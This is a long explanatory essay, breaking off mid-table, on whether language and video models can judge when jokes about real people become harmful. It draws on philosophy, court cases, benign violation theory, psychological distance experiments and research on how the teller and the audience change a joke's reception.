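# Can language and video models judge when humor about real people becomes harmful?

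## What does it mean for a joke about a real person to do harm?

Much everyday humor is about real people. Friends tease one another, colleagues do impressions of the boss, cartoonists draw politicians as animals, and strangers share clips of people falling over. Psychologists call humor that belittles a person or group disparagement humor. Much of it is welcome, sometimes even to its target, but some of it does harm. People now ask language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, to judge whether a post is offensive or to write a birthday roast. Other models interpret or generate video. Whether any of these systems can tell harmless mockery from harmful mockery depends on what counts as harm, and people who argue about jokes use that word to mean several different things.

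Whether a joke does harm usually depends on more than its wording. The philosopher David Benatar, in *Taking Humour (Ethics) Seriously, But Not Too Seriously*, argues that blanket condemnations of a type of joke mostly fail. The same joke may be wrong when it expresses the teller's contempt but fine when told by someone who feels none. Place and timing matter too. A filthy joke may suit a bar but not a cemetery, and a joke about a tragedy can come too soon.

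Suppose Joan Pettifer, a town councillor, falls off a stage at a public meeting and breaks her wrist. Somebody jokes, "Councillor Pettifer promised to get closer to the voters. She made it to the front row, wrist first." The teller could be Pettifer, a friend, a rival on the council or a stranger. The joke could come the next day or five years later, as text or over video of the fall. That makes sixteen versions of the joke, and the audience can vary too. Few people would object if Pettifer opened a speech with it five years later, but more would object if a rival posted the same words with the footage while her arm was in plaster.

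### Offence, hurt and harm

Offence is an onlooker's judgment that a joke is wrong or upsetting, which researchers usually collect as a rating. Hurt is the distress the target feels. Harm is damage to the target or to other people, including hurt, loss of reputation or worse treatment.

Offence, hurt and harm can easily occur separately. Suppose Pettifer tells the joke at her own retirement party, and a guest whose mother died after a fall finds it tasteless. The guest is offended, but Pettifer is neither hurt nor harmed. Or suppose a friend tells it at dinner and everyone laughs, including Pettifer, but she lies awake afterwards, hurt and worried about looking frail. Nobody at the table took offence. (Teasers and the people they tease often see the same remark differently.) Or suppose the rival's version goes round a group chat that she never sees. The members find it mild and funny, so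 nobody is offended and she isn't hurt, but it harms her because they come to take her less seriously and pass her over as committee chair in the spring.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg drew similar lines for criminal law in the 1980s. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) explains that, for Feinberg, being offended necessarily means feeling offended, whereas a person can be harmed without noticing. Feinberg's examples of pure offence involve bus passengers who do revolting things, such as eating vomit. They injure nobody, but they are a nuisance, like a stench, because the other passengers cannot ignore them. In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg also refused to equate harm with suffering. According to *Taming the Beast*, Henberg's review of that book, this is because unusually sensitive people may feel hurt by permissible acts, and a person's reputation can suffer without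 their knowledge. Feinberg therefore defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, and he wanted the criminal law to deal only with setbacks that also violate someone's rights.

By that definition, Pettifer's bad night might not count as harm. This seems too narrow for jokes, since distress is often a target's main complaint. It makes sense to treat hurt as one form of harm while keeping Feinberg's point that harm can occur without it. Benatar, by contrast, lists offence itself among the psychological harms of humor, along with embarrassment and feeling demeaned, but he gives it little weight. If offence alone made a joke wrong, the most easily offended people could veto everyone else's humor. He would ask whether the offence is warranted and weigh it against the joke's benefits.

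The distinction between offence and harm matters in practice because researchers who test language models need jokes with human judgments attached, and those judgments are usually offence ratings. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) draws on HaHackathon, a collection of 10,000 jokes in which 20 people rated each joke for how funny and how offensive it was. A model that matched those ratings perfectly would have learned to predict offence, but the ratings don't show whether any joke hurt its target or led to someone losing a job.

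### Teller, target, audience and outside judge

Every dispute about whether a joke about a real person did harm involves four roles. The teller makes the joke or passes it on. The target is the person it is about, who may or may not hear it. The audience hears or sees it. The outside judge, who may be a moderator, a court, a survey respondent or a language model, gives a verdict. One person can fill two roles, as Pettifer does when she jokes about herself.

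A target is also different from a topic. *The joke and the joker*, a study of the British comedian Jimmy Carr's 2021 joke about the Nazi murder of Roma people, contrasts the joke with *Blackadder Goes Forth*, a television comedy set in the trenches of the First World War. The topic of *Blackadder* is the trenches, and its target is the war rather than the men dying in it. In Carr's joke, the victims are the target. Similarly, a joke about the council's refusal to pay for a stage with a railing could have Pettifer's fall as its topic and the council as its target.

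A joke reaches new audiences as it spreads. Carr's live audience had chosen to see him and knew roughly what to expect. Netflix viewers had also chosen the show, but they weren't in the room. Months later, people saw the joke as a short clip on social media, often without having chosen to watch comedy at all, and much of the anger came then. Anyone who asks whether "the audience" found a joke offensive has to say which of these groups they mean.

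### When the target is real

A joke about an imaginary female councillor can offend people and reinforce prejudice against women in politics. If the councillor is real, she may hear the joke, and it can damage her reputation. Facts about her also affect what the joke means and whether it is fair.

Reputation is the easiest of these to study experimentally. Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025) describes experiments by Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker. In one, more than 1,300 people watched either a parody or a straightforwardly critical video about one of twenty well-known men. Viewers rated both kinds of video as equally critical, but those who saw the parodies rated the men's reputations lower. Because the videos could differ in other ways, a follow-up with nearly 300 people provides stronger evidence. Participants saw a photograph of the soccer manager José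 Mourinho with a satirical headline, a critical headline or none, and the satirical headline produced the lowest ratings. This effect didn't depend on Mourinho seeing the headline or feeling anything about it. Participants rated him soon after viewing, as in the video experiment, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts or whether it leads to worse treatment.

Making the joke may also do little harm to the rival's own reputation. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, other research has found that people tend to view critics who use satire more favorably than people who gossip.

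A real case similar to Pettifer's shows how facts bear on whether a joke does harm. The European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu c. Portugal* (2022) concerned a local politician in the Portuguese town of Elvas who in 2008 posted three cartoons by a local painter on his blog. They showed a white-haired donkey in a suit beside a bare-breasted sow in lace stockings and high heels. A stranger would see only farm animals, but the Elvas court, after hearing witnesses, held that the donkey was the mayor and the sow a councillor known as his right hand, and that putting them side by side hinted at an affair. It found that the cartoons had caused her anxiety and sadness and had affected her personal and professional relationships. In 2014 it convicted the blogger of aggravated defamation and fined him €1,800. He counted as a teller of the joke because he had shared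 the cartoons, even though he had not drawn them.

The European Court later found that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression. Balzaretti (2022), in *Political Satire and Sexist Stereotypes*, sets out the court's reasons: elected representatives must expect satire, the cartoons mocked the whole council rather than this councillor, the blogger took them down when he learned of her complaint, and the Portuguese courts had never properly assessed how far his blog reached. These reasons concern the situation, and none of them denies that she suffered. Three of the seven judges agreed with the result but wrote separately about harm to people other than the target. They saw the sexist stereotypes in the drawings as part of how women in politics come to face contempt.

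### Friends, private people, public figures and the dead

Friends often have an understanding that they may mock each other. *A Defense of Offensive Jokes* (2020), an article in the opinion magazine Quillette, borrows the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown's idea of a joking relationship, a bond that allows "permitted disrespect". Each person owes the other jokes, must take a turn as the butt, and must not take offence. But a friend who follows these rules may still be hurt and have no acceptable way to say so.

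A private person has made no such bargain with the strangers who see a clip of her. She probably also has no public record, so the joke is all most viewers know about her. Jazaieri and Rucker repeated their main experiment with an invented man who was not famous, and satire again hurt his reputation more than direct criticism did. In another experiment with 477 people, the extra damage from satire disappeared when viewers first imagined a relaxed, pleasant meeting with the target. If imagining contact can remove that damage, people who actually know Pettifer may think no less of her after the joke, while strangers do.

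Public figures have to put up with more, at least when the joke concerns what they do in public. The law is not consistent on this. The European Court asked for greater tolerance of satire about elected people, while the Portuguese penal code raises the penalty for defamation by half when the victim holds municipal office. Some famous people are also less able to bear mockery. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ward v. Commission des droits de la personne* (2021) arose from a stand-up show in which Mike Ward mocked Jérémy Gabriel, a well-known singer who was still at school and had a disability. Gabriel testified that the jokes led to mockery at school and suicidal thoughts, as The Hub, a Canadian commentary site, reported. By five votes to four, the judges found no unlawful discrimination. The majority accepted that such mockery may be "repugnant", but held that Ward had picked Gabriel for his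 fame and that a reasonable person would not take the jokes as inciting others to detest him. Because the claim was for discrimination and not defamation, the ruling is poor evidence on whether the jokes did harm in the ordinary sense, as Gabriel's account clearly indicates they did.

Jokes about the dead are common; Benatar mentions the flurry that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. Such jokes can hurt the living, though the dead cannot hear them or feel hurt. The Auschwitz Memorial and the Traveller Movement, a British charity, condemned Carr's joke for fuelling racism, which would harm Roma people alive today. Whether a joke can also harm the dead themselves depends on the definition of harm. It cannot if harm requires suffering, but perhaps it can if harm means a setback to interests and a person's interest in their good name can survive death.

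### How a model gives a verdict

A language model responds with text to a prompt, which is the text a user or researcher gives it. A verdict is a response that takes the form of a label such as "offensive", a score, an explanation, or all of these. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) uses a typical design. The prompt gives the model the role of "a careful fairness and toxicity judge", along with a post and a description of one person who might rate it. The model then writes out what the post means, whom it is about, whose norm it might break, and how a broad pool of people would divide over it. Finally, it gives the share of that pool who would find the post offensive, in steps of a tenth, and a yes or no.

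Labels and scores are easy to check against human answers, but a model can get them right by luck. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey of computational humor, point out that a coherent explanation of a joke almost never comes about by accident, though judging explanations takes far more work. Even a good explanation is more generated text, and it may not describe what produced the label. The prompt also limits what the model can base its verdict on. If it includes the Pettifer joke but not who told it or when, the model cannot tell whether the joke came from her own speech or her rival's post.

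A video-understanding model takes a clip, often as sampled still frames with or without sound, and returns text about it. It has to infer from the recording that the woman on the floor is Pettifer and that she is injured, and to work out whether she is the one laughing, all of which a written prompt could state. A video-generating model does the opposite, producing a new clip from a description. It could show Pettifer falling from a stage she never stood on, and viewers might take the clip for a real recording.

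People ask these systems to do three easily confused things: give their own judgment of a joke, predict how a particular audience will react to it, and decide whether to write it at all.

Prediction has the clearest standard of success, which *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) defines mathematically. For a joke x and a group of people g, Yₕ(x) is the judgment of one member h, from 0 for acceptable to 1 for offensive. The model has to predict the group's average judgment, f(x, g) = E[Yₕ(x)], where E is the expected value for a randomly drawn member h. If 30 percent of the town's residents would call the Pettifer joke offensive and the rest would call it acceptable, the right answer for residents is 0.3, regardless of the model's own verdict. A survey can estimate the true average. But because Pettifer is only one of thousands of residents, a model could predict the town's reaction exactly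 and still be wrong about hers.

A model's own verdict has no such answer key until someone decides whose judgment should count. The verdict can also legitimately differ from the model's prediction, as when a model predicts that the rival's supporters will love the joke but still judges it cruel.

Deciding whether to write a joke is different again, because the model is then telling the joke, or at least writing it for someone else to tell. Kim and colleagues asked models for jokes from a specified kind of speaker about a specified kind of target and counted how often the models refused. They treated a request as fulfilled if the model produced a joke, even if it added warnings. A refusal does not necessarily mean that the model would rate the joke as harmful, since a developer may have trained it to avoid mocking any named person. Writing the joke does not show that the model approves of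 it, either.

The same researchers also had models infer whether a speaker's intention was benign, malicious or uncertain. This is closer to judging whether a joke does harm, but a well-meant joke can still hurt someone, as when the friend at dinner meant well and Pettifer lay awake anyway.

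## How does distance change what people will laugh at?

Most people would expect the Pettifer joke to be better received five years after the fall than the next morning. Psychologists have built this intuition into a theory of humor. The theory also implies that if Pettifer had merely stumbled and lost a shoe, the joke would be less funny after five years.

### Benign violation theory

McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, proposed that people find a situation funny if and only if they see it as a violation and as benign at the same time. A violation is anything that threatens someone's sense of how the world ought to be, such as a physical attack, an insult to a person's dignity, or a breach of moral, social or linguistic rules. A violation is benign if it also seems acceptable.

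A joke can therefore fail in two ways. People who see only the violation are upset or disgusted, and people who see nothing wrong have nothing to laugh at. Tickling can fail in both ways. The laughter stops if the tickler becomes too rough, and people cannot tickle themselves because they pose no threat to themselves. In Pettifer's case, a paramedic who splinted her arm might find the joke cruel, while someone who thinks she hopped down unhurt might not see the joke. Both would rate it low for funniness, and only an offence rating would tell them apart, so a low funniness score is poor evidence that a joke went too far.

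McGraw and Warren tested whether amused people see the same behavior as both wrong and not wrong. They had 73 people on a university campus read about a man whose dying father told him to do whatever he wished with the father's ashes. In one version the son buried the ashes, and in the other he snorted them. A research assistant who did not know which version each person had read watched for smiles and laughter. The snorting version amused 32 percent of its readers, and the burial version 8 percent. Participants then answered whether they could see the son's behavior as wrong, and whether they could see it as not wrong. Of those who could see it both ways, 44 percent had smiled or laughed, compared with 13 percent of the others. This fits the theory, but the questions came after the laughter, and people who have just laughed at something may be more willing to call it okay.

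They also proposed three conditions that can make a violation seem benign. One is a competing norm that permits it. The son showed no respect for the dead, but he followed his father's instructions. Another is weak commitment to the violated norm. The third is psychological distance, the sense that the violation is far away.

Their test of commitment used a news story about a church that raffled off a Hummer, a large and expensive car, to attract members. Eighty students read either this story or one in which a credit union held the raffle. Among the 39 who read about the church, 92 percent of those who never went to church were amused, compared with 62 percent of churchgoers. The researchers could not assign people to attend church, so some other difference between the groups may explain the gap. The two groups reported disgust about equally often, at 69 and 65 percent, and nearly half of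 all readers of the church story were both amused and disgusted. People who laugh at a joke about Pettifer may therefore also think it is wrong, so a moderator can't treat their laughter as approval.

### Four kinds of distance

Researchers usually distinguish four kinds of psychological distance: temporal, spatial, social, and hypothetical. A fall five years ago is more distant than one yesterday, and a fall on another continent is more distant than one in the local hall. Pettifer's fall is more distant for a stranger than for Pettifer's sister, and the same fall in a sitcom is more distant than Pettifer's because it is imagined.

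McGraw, Warren and colleagues (2012) argued in *Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?* that the effect of all four kinds of distance depends on how severe the event is. They reasoned that distance reduces threat. A severe event is too threatening to seem benign up close, but distance can make the threat acceptable. A mild event is acceptable even up close, and distance removes the small threat that makes it funny. Tragedies should therefore become funnier with distance, and mishaps less funny.

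The prediction is easier to check with some notation. A context shift is the change in a rating when the joke or event stays the same and one fact about the situation changes. If H(s, d) is the average funniness rating for an event of severity s at distance d, the context shift for distance is

Δ(s) = H(s, far) − H(s, near).

The theory predicts that Δ is positive for severe events and negative for mild ones. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction because the effect of one variable depends on the level of the other.

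The prediction about mild mishaps is more informative than the one about tragedies, since many theories can explain why distance makes tragedies funnier. Superiority theory, for example, holds that people laugh when they feel a sudden triumph over someone, which is easier when the victim is another person or their own past self. It doesn't obviously explain why a friend's small mistake should be funnier than a stranger's. McGraw and colleagues acknowledged that an older theory, in which humor peaks at a moderate level of arousal, could also explain their results. Humor researchers have largely abandoned that theory, partly because some experiments found that amusement keeps rising with arousal.

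### Hit by a car, or stubbing a toe

The 2012 paper reports five experiments. In the simplest, 87 undergraduates chose which of two events they would be more likely to find humorous. Ninety-nine percent chose being hit by a car five years ago over being hit by a car yesterday, but only 18 percent chose stubbing a toe five years ago over stubbing a toe yesterday.

The reversal is very large, but the wording of the question makes its purpose nearly obvious. Each student saw the two dates side by side and had to pick one, even if neither event seemed funny. The answers are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The toe question also asked about "your toe", so some students were probably imagining their own accidents rather than laughing at someone else's.

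In another experiment, 70 people recruited online described something from their own lives that had become either more or less funny over time. The events that had become funnier were more severe, averaging 3.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.52 for those that had become less funny. The experiment used real events, but it relied on people remembering how amused they were at the time.

In the other three experiments, participants gave ratings from 0 to 5. In one, 90 students read an online exchange in which a young woman, Cara, urges her friends to join her in donating to Haiti by text message, and then discovers that the donations go on her phone bill. Some students read that she had given $1,880, and others that she had given $50. Each student rated the exchange twice, once imagining Cara as a close friend and once as a stranger.

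The next experiment used two photographs, one of a man with his finger sticking out of his eye socket and one of a man with a frozen beard. The experimenters told some of the 67 students that the pictures came from a website of real, unaltered photographs, and told the rest that they came from a website of fakes. Each student heard only one description, so the purpose of the experiment was much harder to guess. In the last experiment, each of 350 people from an online panel saw one of the same photographs, either large, so that it looked near, or small and further to the right, so that it looked far away.

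| What varied (near, then far) | Severe event | Mild event |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, then stranger | Lost $1,880: 2.18 to 2.65 (shift +0.47) | Lost $50: 2.69 to 2.00 (shift −0.69) |
| Photo described as real, then as fake | Finger through eye socket: 1.01 to 1.50 (+0.49) | Frozen beard: 2.88 to 2.22 (−0.66) |
| Photo large, then small | Finger through eye socket: 0.57 to 0.90 (+0.33) | Frozen beard: 1.71 to 1.33 (−0.38) |

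All six shifts go in the predicted direction, and the interaction was statistically significant each time, but the individual results for the gruesome photograph are weaker. If describing the photo as "real" or "fake" made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 14 percent of the time. For the large and small versions, the figure is 6 percent. The photo experiments therefore give less support to the familiar claim that distance makes terrible things funnier than to the surprising claim about mild ones.

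Distance made the gruesome finger photo somewhat funnier, but still not very funny. Even when people thought it was fake, they rated it only 1.50 out of 5, well below the frozen beard under either description.

The experiment with real and fake photos is probably the most useful for thinking about models, because only a sentence about the picture's origin changed. The experiment on picture size is harder to interpret because a smaller photograph shows less gore, and this alone might make it easier to take.

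### Jokes about a hurricane

Most of these experiments compare one near point with one far point, so they don't measure what happens in between. If distance gradually reduces threat, jokes about a severe event should work best during a middle period, when the event no longer frightens people but still matters to them.

In *The Rise and Fall of Humor*, McGraw, Williams and Warren (2014) studied how funny people found jokes about Hurricane Sandy as time passed after it struck the north-eastern United States in late October 2012. They collected ratings from 1,064 people on ten dates. Funniness was at a low point on day 15, peaked on day 36 and had fallen again by day 99.

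On their account, the jokes failed on day 15 because the disaster still felt threatening and on day 99 because it no longer did. But the later decline may have a simpler explanation. By February people may have forgotten the details the jokes depended on, or grown tired of jokes about the storm.

The researchers also saw the ratings before choosing to compare days 15, 36 and 99. With ten dates, some averages will be higher than others by chance, and picking out the peak and the low points tends to exaggerate any real change. The results make a rise and fall plausible, but they don't support a rule that jokes about a disaster become acceptable after five weeks. A new study that chose its dates in advance would be much more convincing.

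Geographical distance had no significant effect on how funny people found the jokes. This doesn't fit well with the theory, which treats space as one of four interchangeable kinds of distance. Making a picture an inch smaller had apparently changed people's ratings in 2012, but distance from an actual disaster made no detectable difference. Perhaps people far from the storm had family in its path or watched it constantly on the news, so it felt close to them anyway. If so, anyone who wants to predict a reaction to a joke needs to know how distant the event feels, which can't be determined from physical distance alone.

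### Trouble for a neighboring theory

Much of the research on psychological distance comes from construal-level theory, which psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about distant things. Someone invited to a wedding next year thinks about love and celebration, but the day before, they think about shoes and how to get there from the hotel. Hundreds of published experiments test the theory's predictions, but recent attempts to repeat some of them have gone badly.

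*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether distance makes people think more abstractly. It is a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data. Seventy-eight laboratories contributed results from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Each participant imagined actions in a near or a distant situation, and for each action chose between an abstract and a concrete description. For example, "locking a door" could be described abstractly as securing the house or concretely as putting a key in the lock.

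The table gives each effect as d, the difference between the near and distant groups measured in standard deviations. A positive number means distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts. The last column shows how much more distant the "distant" situation felt, according to a separate check.

| Kind of distance | Effect on abstraction (95% confidence interval) | Effect in the original study | Effect on felt distance |
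|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Spatial | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| Social | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | no single original | 1.58 |
| Hypothetical | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | no single original | 1.98 |

The effect of time was less than a tenth of its original size, and the effects of spatial and hypothetical distance were indistinguishable from zero. The effect of social distance was the opposite of what was predicted, apparently because of a fault in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions sounded more positive than its concrete ones, and people tend to describe their friends' actions positively. Once Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, the effect fell to 0.006. The distant situations did feel much more distant, so weak manipulations cannot explain these results.

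*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract from the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate. The auditors chose the studies at random and repeated them with samples two and a half times as large, 6,513 people in all.

None of this directly refutes the claim about humor, because abstraction and threat are different things. Construal-level theory is about how people describe an event to themselves, while benign violation theory requires only that a distant event feel less threatening. After five years, a person could think about Pettifer's fall in exactly the same concrete detail and no longer find it upsetting. Nobody in the multi-lab study rated a joke or a threat. McGraw and colleagues had argued in 2012 that abstraction could not easily account for their results. More abstract thinking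 might help people see a tragedy in several ways at once, but it would not explain why closeness makes a mishap funnier. In *You Must Be Joking!*, however, Kant and Norman (2019) describe benign violation theory as building on construal-level theory.

The failures still give some reason to doubt the humor results. According to Calderon and colleagues, the median earlier experiment on distance and abstraction had 70 participants, whereas detecting an effect as small as the one they found for time would take almost 5,000. The five humor experiments from 2012 come from the same period and a similar research tradition, and four of them had between 67 and 90 participants. Their reported effects are larger, so they did not need thousands of participants, but small published studies tend to overestimate effects.

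### Have other researchers found the same thing?

The evidence that distance reduces threat also has a weakness. McGraw and colleagues cited a 2008 study by Lawrence Williams and John Bargh in which people plotted two points on a grid. Plotting the points far apart was supposed to make people feel more distant from things in general, and those who did so found a violent story less distressing. McGraw and Warren had used the same method in a 2010 experiment. Students plotted points about 16 or 4 centimeters apart, and 40 of them then read about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. The story amused 73 percent of the "far" group and 39 percent of the "near" group, with almost no difference in disgust.

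It would be surprising if a few centimeters on graph paper could do that. Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012), in *Priming of Social Distance?*, used the same method to test people's judgments of social closeness and of food, and found no sign of the original effects. FORRT's *Keeping One's Distance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two failed attempts to repeat parts of the 2008 study. Pashler and colleagues did not test distress at violent stories or amusement at disgusting ones, so the chicken result could in principle hold, but it deserves very little weight until someone repeats it.

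McGraw and colleagues also cited better evidence that distance reduces threat, from studies of the September 11, 2001, attacks. People who were further from the attacks felt less threatened and reported less anxiety and post-traumatic stress. These studies involve real distance from a real danger, but they are not experiments and do not measure humor.

No direct replication of the 2012 humor experiments seems to be on record. FORRT's atlas lists 32 studies on its page for *Social Psychological and Personality Science*, the journal that published the Sandy study, but the Sandy study is not among them. The atlas is far from complete, so someone may have attempted a replication. The closest thing to a retest of the friend and stranger result is *The Impact of Culture and Social Distance on Humor Appreciation, Sharing, and Production* (Cao, Hou and colleagues, 2023), which found that Chinese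 participants preferred jokes about strangers while Americans showed no reliable difference.

The core claim about benign violations has held up better. In *Are Benign Violations Necessary for Humor?*, Earleywine and Mankoff gave 487 students four of the scenarios from 2010, including the one about snorting ashes. For all four, students who rated the behavior as both wrong and not wrong found it funnier than the other students did, by 0.45 to 1.08 standard deviations.

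Along with the 2010 scenarios, Earleywine and Mankoff included jokes that seemed harmless, such as one about an atom that has lost an electron and is "positive" about it. Many students saw nothing wrong in these jokes and still laughed. Three of the four new jokes were even funnier than the average 2010 scenario to students who gave them zero for wrongness. Earleywine and Mankoff concluded that a benign violation is enough for humor but not necessary. A defender of the theory could reply that a pun violates a rule of language, and that students would hardly call this "wrong" on a questionnaire. That defense relies on making violations very easy to find, which also makes the theory harder to test.

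In *Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not*, Warren and McGraw (2016) reported six further studies in which benign violations distinguished funny from unfunny experiences better than incongruity did, the mismatch that most humor theories emphasize. The theory's proponents ran these studies, so the results don't replace independent work. The dispute about puns matters less for mockery of real people, because a joke at someone's expense nearly always contains something that could count as wrong.

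### Hardly any of the jokes are about a named person

None of the experiments from 2010 and 2012 asked people to judge a joke about an identified living individual. Some of the material was based on real people. According to Earleywine and Mankoff, the story of the snorted ashes draws on one about Keith Richards, the Rolling Stones guitarist, but participants read only about "Keith". Cara's exchange came from a website that collects embarrassing posts. The 2010 scenarios mention Jimmy Dean, but as a company that sells pork products. Many of the items are events or pictures rather than jokes, so nobody is telling them or choosing to mock anyone.

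Rice (2024), in *Why Disparagement Humor Is Funny*, a thesis at Western Carolina University, is a rare exception, applying benign violation theory to memes mocking Joe Biden and, for comparison, memes mocking Floridians. Naming a target makes the effect of distance harder to isolate. Most Americans have never met Biden, which makes him socially distant, yet many have strong feelings about him. Someone who detests a politician and someone who has never heard of him may be equally distant from him socially, but they will react differently to a joke about him. An experiment that describes its target only as "a stranger" leaves out such feelings.

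### What the theory predicts for the councillor

To apply the theory to Pettifer, someone first has to decide how severe her fall was. A broken wrist lies somewhere between a stubbed toe and being hit by a car. If the joke became funnier over five years, a supporter of the theory could call the fall a tragedy, and if it became less funny, a mishap, so either result would seem to confirm the theory. Having one group of people rate the severity of the fall before another group rates the joke would avoid this problem.

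If the first group decides that the broken wrist is fairly severe, the joke should do badly the next morning and better some months later, and it may eventually fade as people forget the fall. On any given day it should amuse strangers more than Pettifer's friends. If she had only lost a shoe, the best time for the joke would be that same evening, among people who know her. If people learned after a year that she would never regain full use of her hand, the event would become more severe, and a joke that had become acceptable might no longer be.

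The theory is less helpful when different kinds of distance conflict. If the rival posts footage of the fall after five years, the event is distant in time, but the video makes it vivid and clearly real. None of the 2012 experiments varied two kinds of distance at once, so they cannot show how many years would offset the vividness of a clip in which viewers hear the bone break. A computer-generated clip raises a similar difficulty. The experiment with real and fake photographs suggests that a label saying "generated" would change how viewers react. But Pettifer really did fall, and viewers who know this may not think of the event as imaginary.

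The predictions are also about what onlookers find funny and acceptable, which is only part of judging harm. "Benign" describes how the joke seems to the person laughing. Distance should make a joke about a serious injury seem more benign to strangers, but Jazaieri and Rucker's experiment with imagined meetings suggests that strangers are also the most likely to think less of Pettifer afterwards.

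## How do the teller and the audience change the verdict?

Benign violation theory describes one person's reaction to one joke. In *You Must Be Joking!*, Kant and Norman argue that this is too narrow, because a joke usually has both a teller and a listener, who may disagree about whether it breaks a rule and whether breaking it is acceptable. A theory that considers one person at a time cannot explain why tellers who mean to amuse people so often offend them.

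### Who feels close to whom

Kant and Norman distinguish several social distances within a single joke. The listener may feel close to or far from the people it mocks, and so may the teller. The listener's guess about the teller's closeness to them affects how the joke seems. For example, a sighted person's joke about blind people may seem kinder to someone who knows that the teller is close to a blind person. The distance between teller and listener also matters, as does the way these distances combine. A sexist joke that offends a woman when a man she doesn't know tells it may amuse her when a close female colleague does.

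This scheme has no separate place for the target. Even if Pettifer were standing beside the teller and listener, she would be part of "the joke", which they feel near to or far from.

Kant and Norman borrow a theory from Joe Magee and Pamela Smith, who propose that the more powerful person in a relationship feels more distant than the less powerful one does. A mayor may feel remote from a junior clerk who feels fairly close to the mayor. If so, a joke has to be harsher to strike the mayor as a violation than to strike the clerk as one, and harsher still to strike the mayor as unacceptable.

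As an invented example, suppose the severity of a joke, s, runs from 0 to 10. For each person, a joke starts to seem like a violation at v and stops seeming benign at m, so it can amuse them only if v < s < m. Let v be 3 and m be 8 for the mayor, and 1 and 5 for the clerk. A joke with a severity of 4 could amuse both of them. At 7, it could amuse the mayor but would offend the clerk. At 2, it could amuse only the clerk, because it wouldn't seem like a violation to the mayor.

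The model implies that a powerful teller with a less powerful listener is the most dangerous combination. Magee and Smith also think powerful people pay less attention to what others feel, so the mayor might not notice that the clerk has stopped smiling. Kant and Norman cite a 1994 survey by Masoud Hemmasi and colleagues that fits this. Respondents said they would be more likely to see a sexual or sexist joke as harassment if it came from a manager rather than a coworker.

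Kant and Norman did not test their model, though. Its account of power relies partly on experiments linking power to abstract thinking, and research on distance and abstraction has replicated poorly.

### Jokes from inside the group

The best-known claim about tellers is that people are allowed to joke about their own group. *It's Only Funny If We Say It* (Thai, Borgella and Sanchez, 2019) tested this claim in three studies that kept the jokes the same and changed the teller.

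In the first study, participants saw a made-up Facebook profile of a gay or straight man who had posted a joke about gay people. They found the joke funnier, less offensive and more acceptable when the man was gay. In the second, the joke was about Asian people and the man was Asian, Black or White. Participants again preferred the joke when the man was Asian, so they were apparently less tolerant of it from the Black man even though he also belonged to a minority. The third study asked how acceptable it was for various people to joke about various groups, and the answers followed the same pattern. These answers are weaker evidence than the ratings in the first two studies, since people may be reporting a rule they know rather than how they would react.

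In The Conversation, Thai and Borgella suggest two reasons. Listeners may assume that a gay man does not want to hurt gay people, and so interpret his joke more kindly. Or they may think that members of a group have a right to mock it, whatever their motives. The studies do not show which explanation is correct. If listeners are judging intentions, a friend who is obviously fond of Pettifer should get away with the joke about her fall, but if they are judging who has the right to tell it, perhaps only Pettifer should.

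Some audiences do not show this tolerance. In *Subversive or sexist*, 238 people heard recordings of jokes about gender, digitally altered to change the speaker's apparent gender. Some of the jokes belittled women and others made fun of sexism. Listeners who score high on hostile sexism, meaning antagonism toward women, are the most likely to enjoy jokes at women's expense, but they rated male speakers as more likeable and less sexist than female speakers.

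People also object to jokes about groups they don't belong to. Strain, Saucier and Martens, in *Sexist Humor in Facebook Profiles* (2015), found that both men and women rated jokes against women as more sexist than neutral jokes, but only women also rated jokes against men as sexist.

### Punching down costs the teller

Comedians often say that a joke should punch up, at someone with more power than the teller, and not down. *Downward-punching disparagement humor harms interpersonal impressions and trust* (Betz and DiDonato, 2024) tested what happens to tellers who ignore this advice. The first experiment had 161 participants and used a sexist joke. The second had 331 participants and used a joke between a boss and an employee.

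In both experiments, tellers who punched down seemed less competent, lower in status and less trustworthy than tellers who punched up. The researchers measured trust with an imaginary game in which participants decided how far to trust the teller with money. Jokes that punched down also seemed less friendly in both experiments, but they seemed especially aggressive only when they were sexist. A boss who mocks an employee may therefore lose people's trust even if nobody finds the joke especially aggressive.

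These judgments are about the teller, so they do not show how much a downward joke hurts its target or whether it damages the target's reputation more than an upward joke would. But they qualify the finding that people view satirists more favorably than gossips, since satirists may lose that advantage when they mock someone weaker.

It can be hard to say whether a joke about a real person punches up or down. The comedian Mike Ward's target, for instance, was a famous singer but also a disabled schoolboy. A resident who jokes about Councillor Pettifer is punching up in local politics, but that description seems wrong if the resident has two million followers and Pettifer has forty. Betz and DiDonato's experiments avoided this difficulty by using relationships in which most people would agree who had the power.

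### Listeners who feel powerful

The listener's power can also affect how they judge a joke. In *The impact of social power on the evaluation of offensive jokes*, Knegtmans, van Dijk and colleagues (2018) asked Dutch students to write about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. The students then rated jokes about disability, ethnicity and gender on seven-point scales. The first experiment had 89 students and 21 jokes, and the second had 164 students and 12 jokes.

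| Average rating | Experiment 1: powerful, powerless | Experiment 2: powerful, powerless |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 3.59, 4.34 | 3.26, 3.72 |
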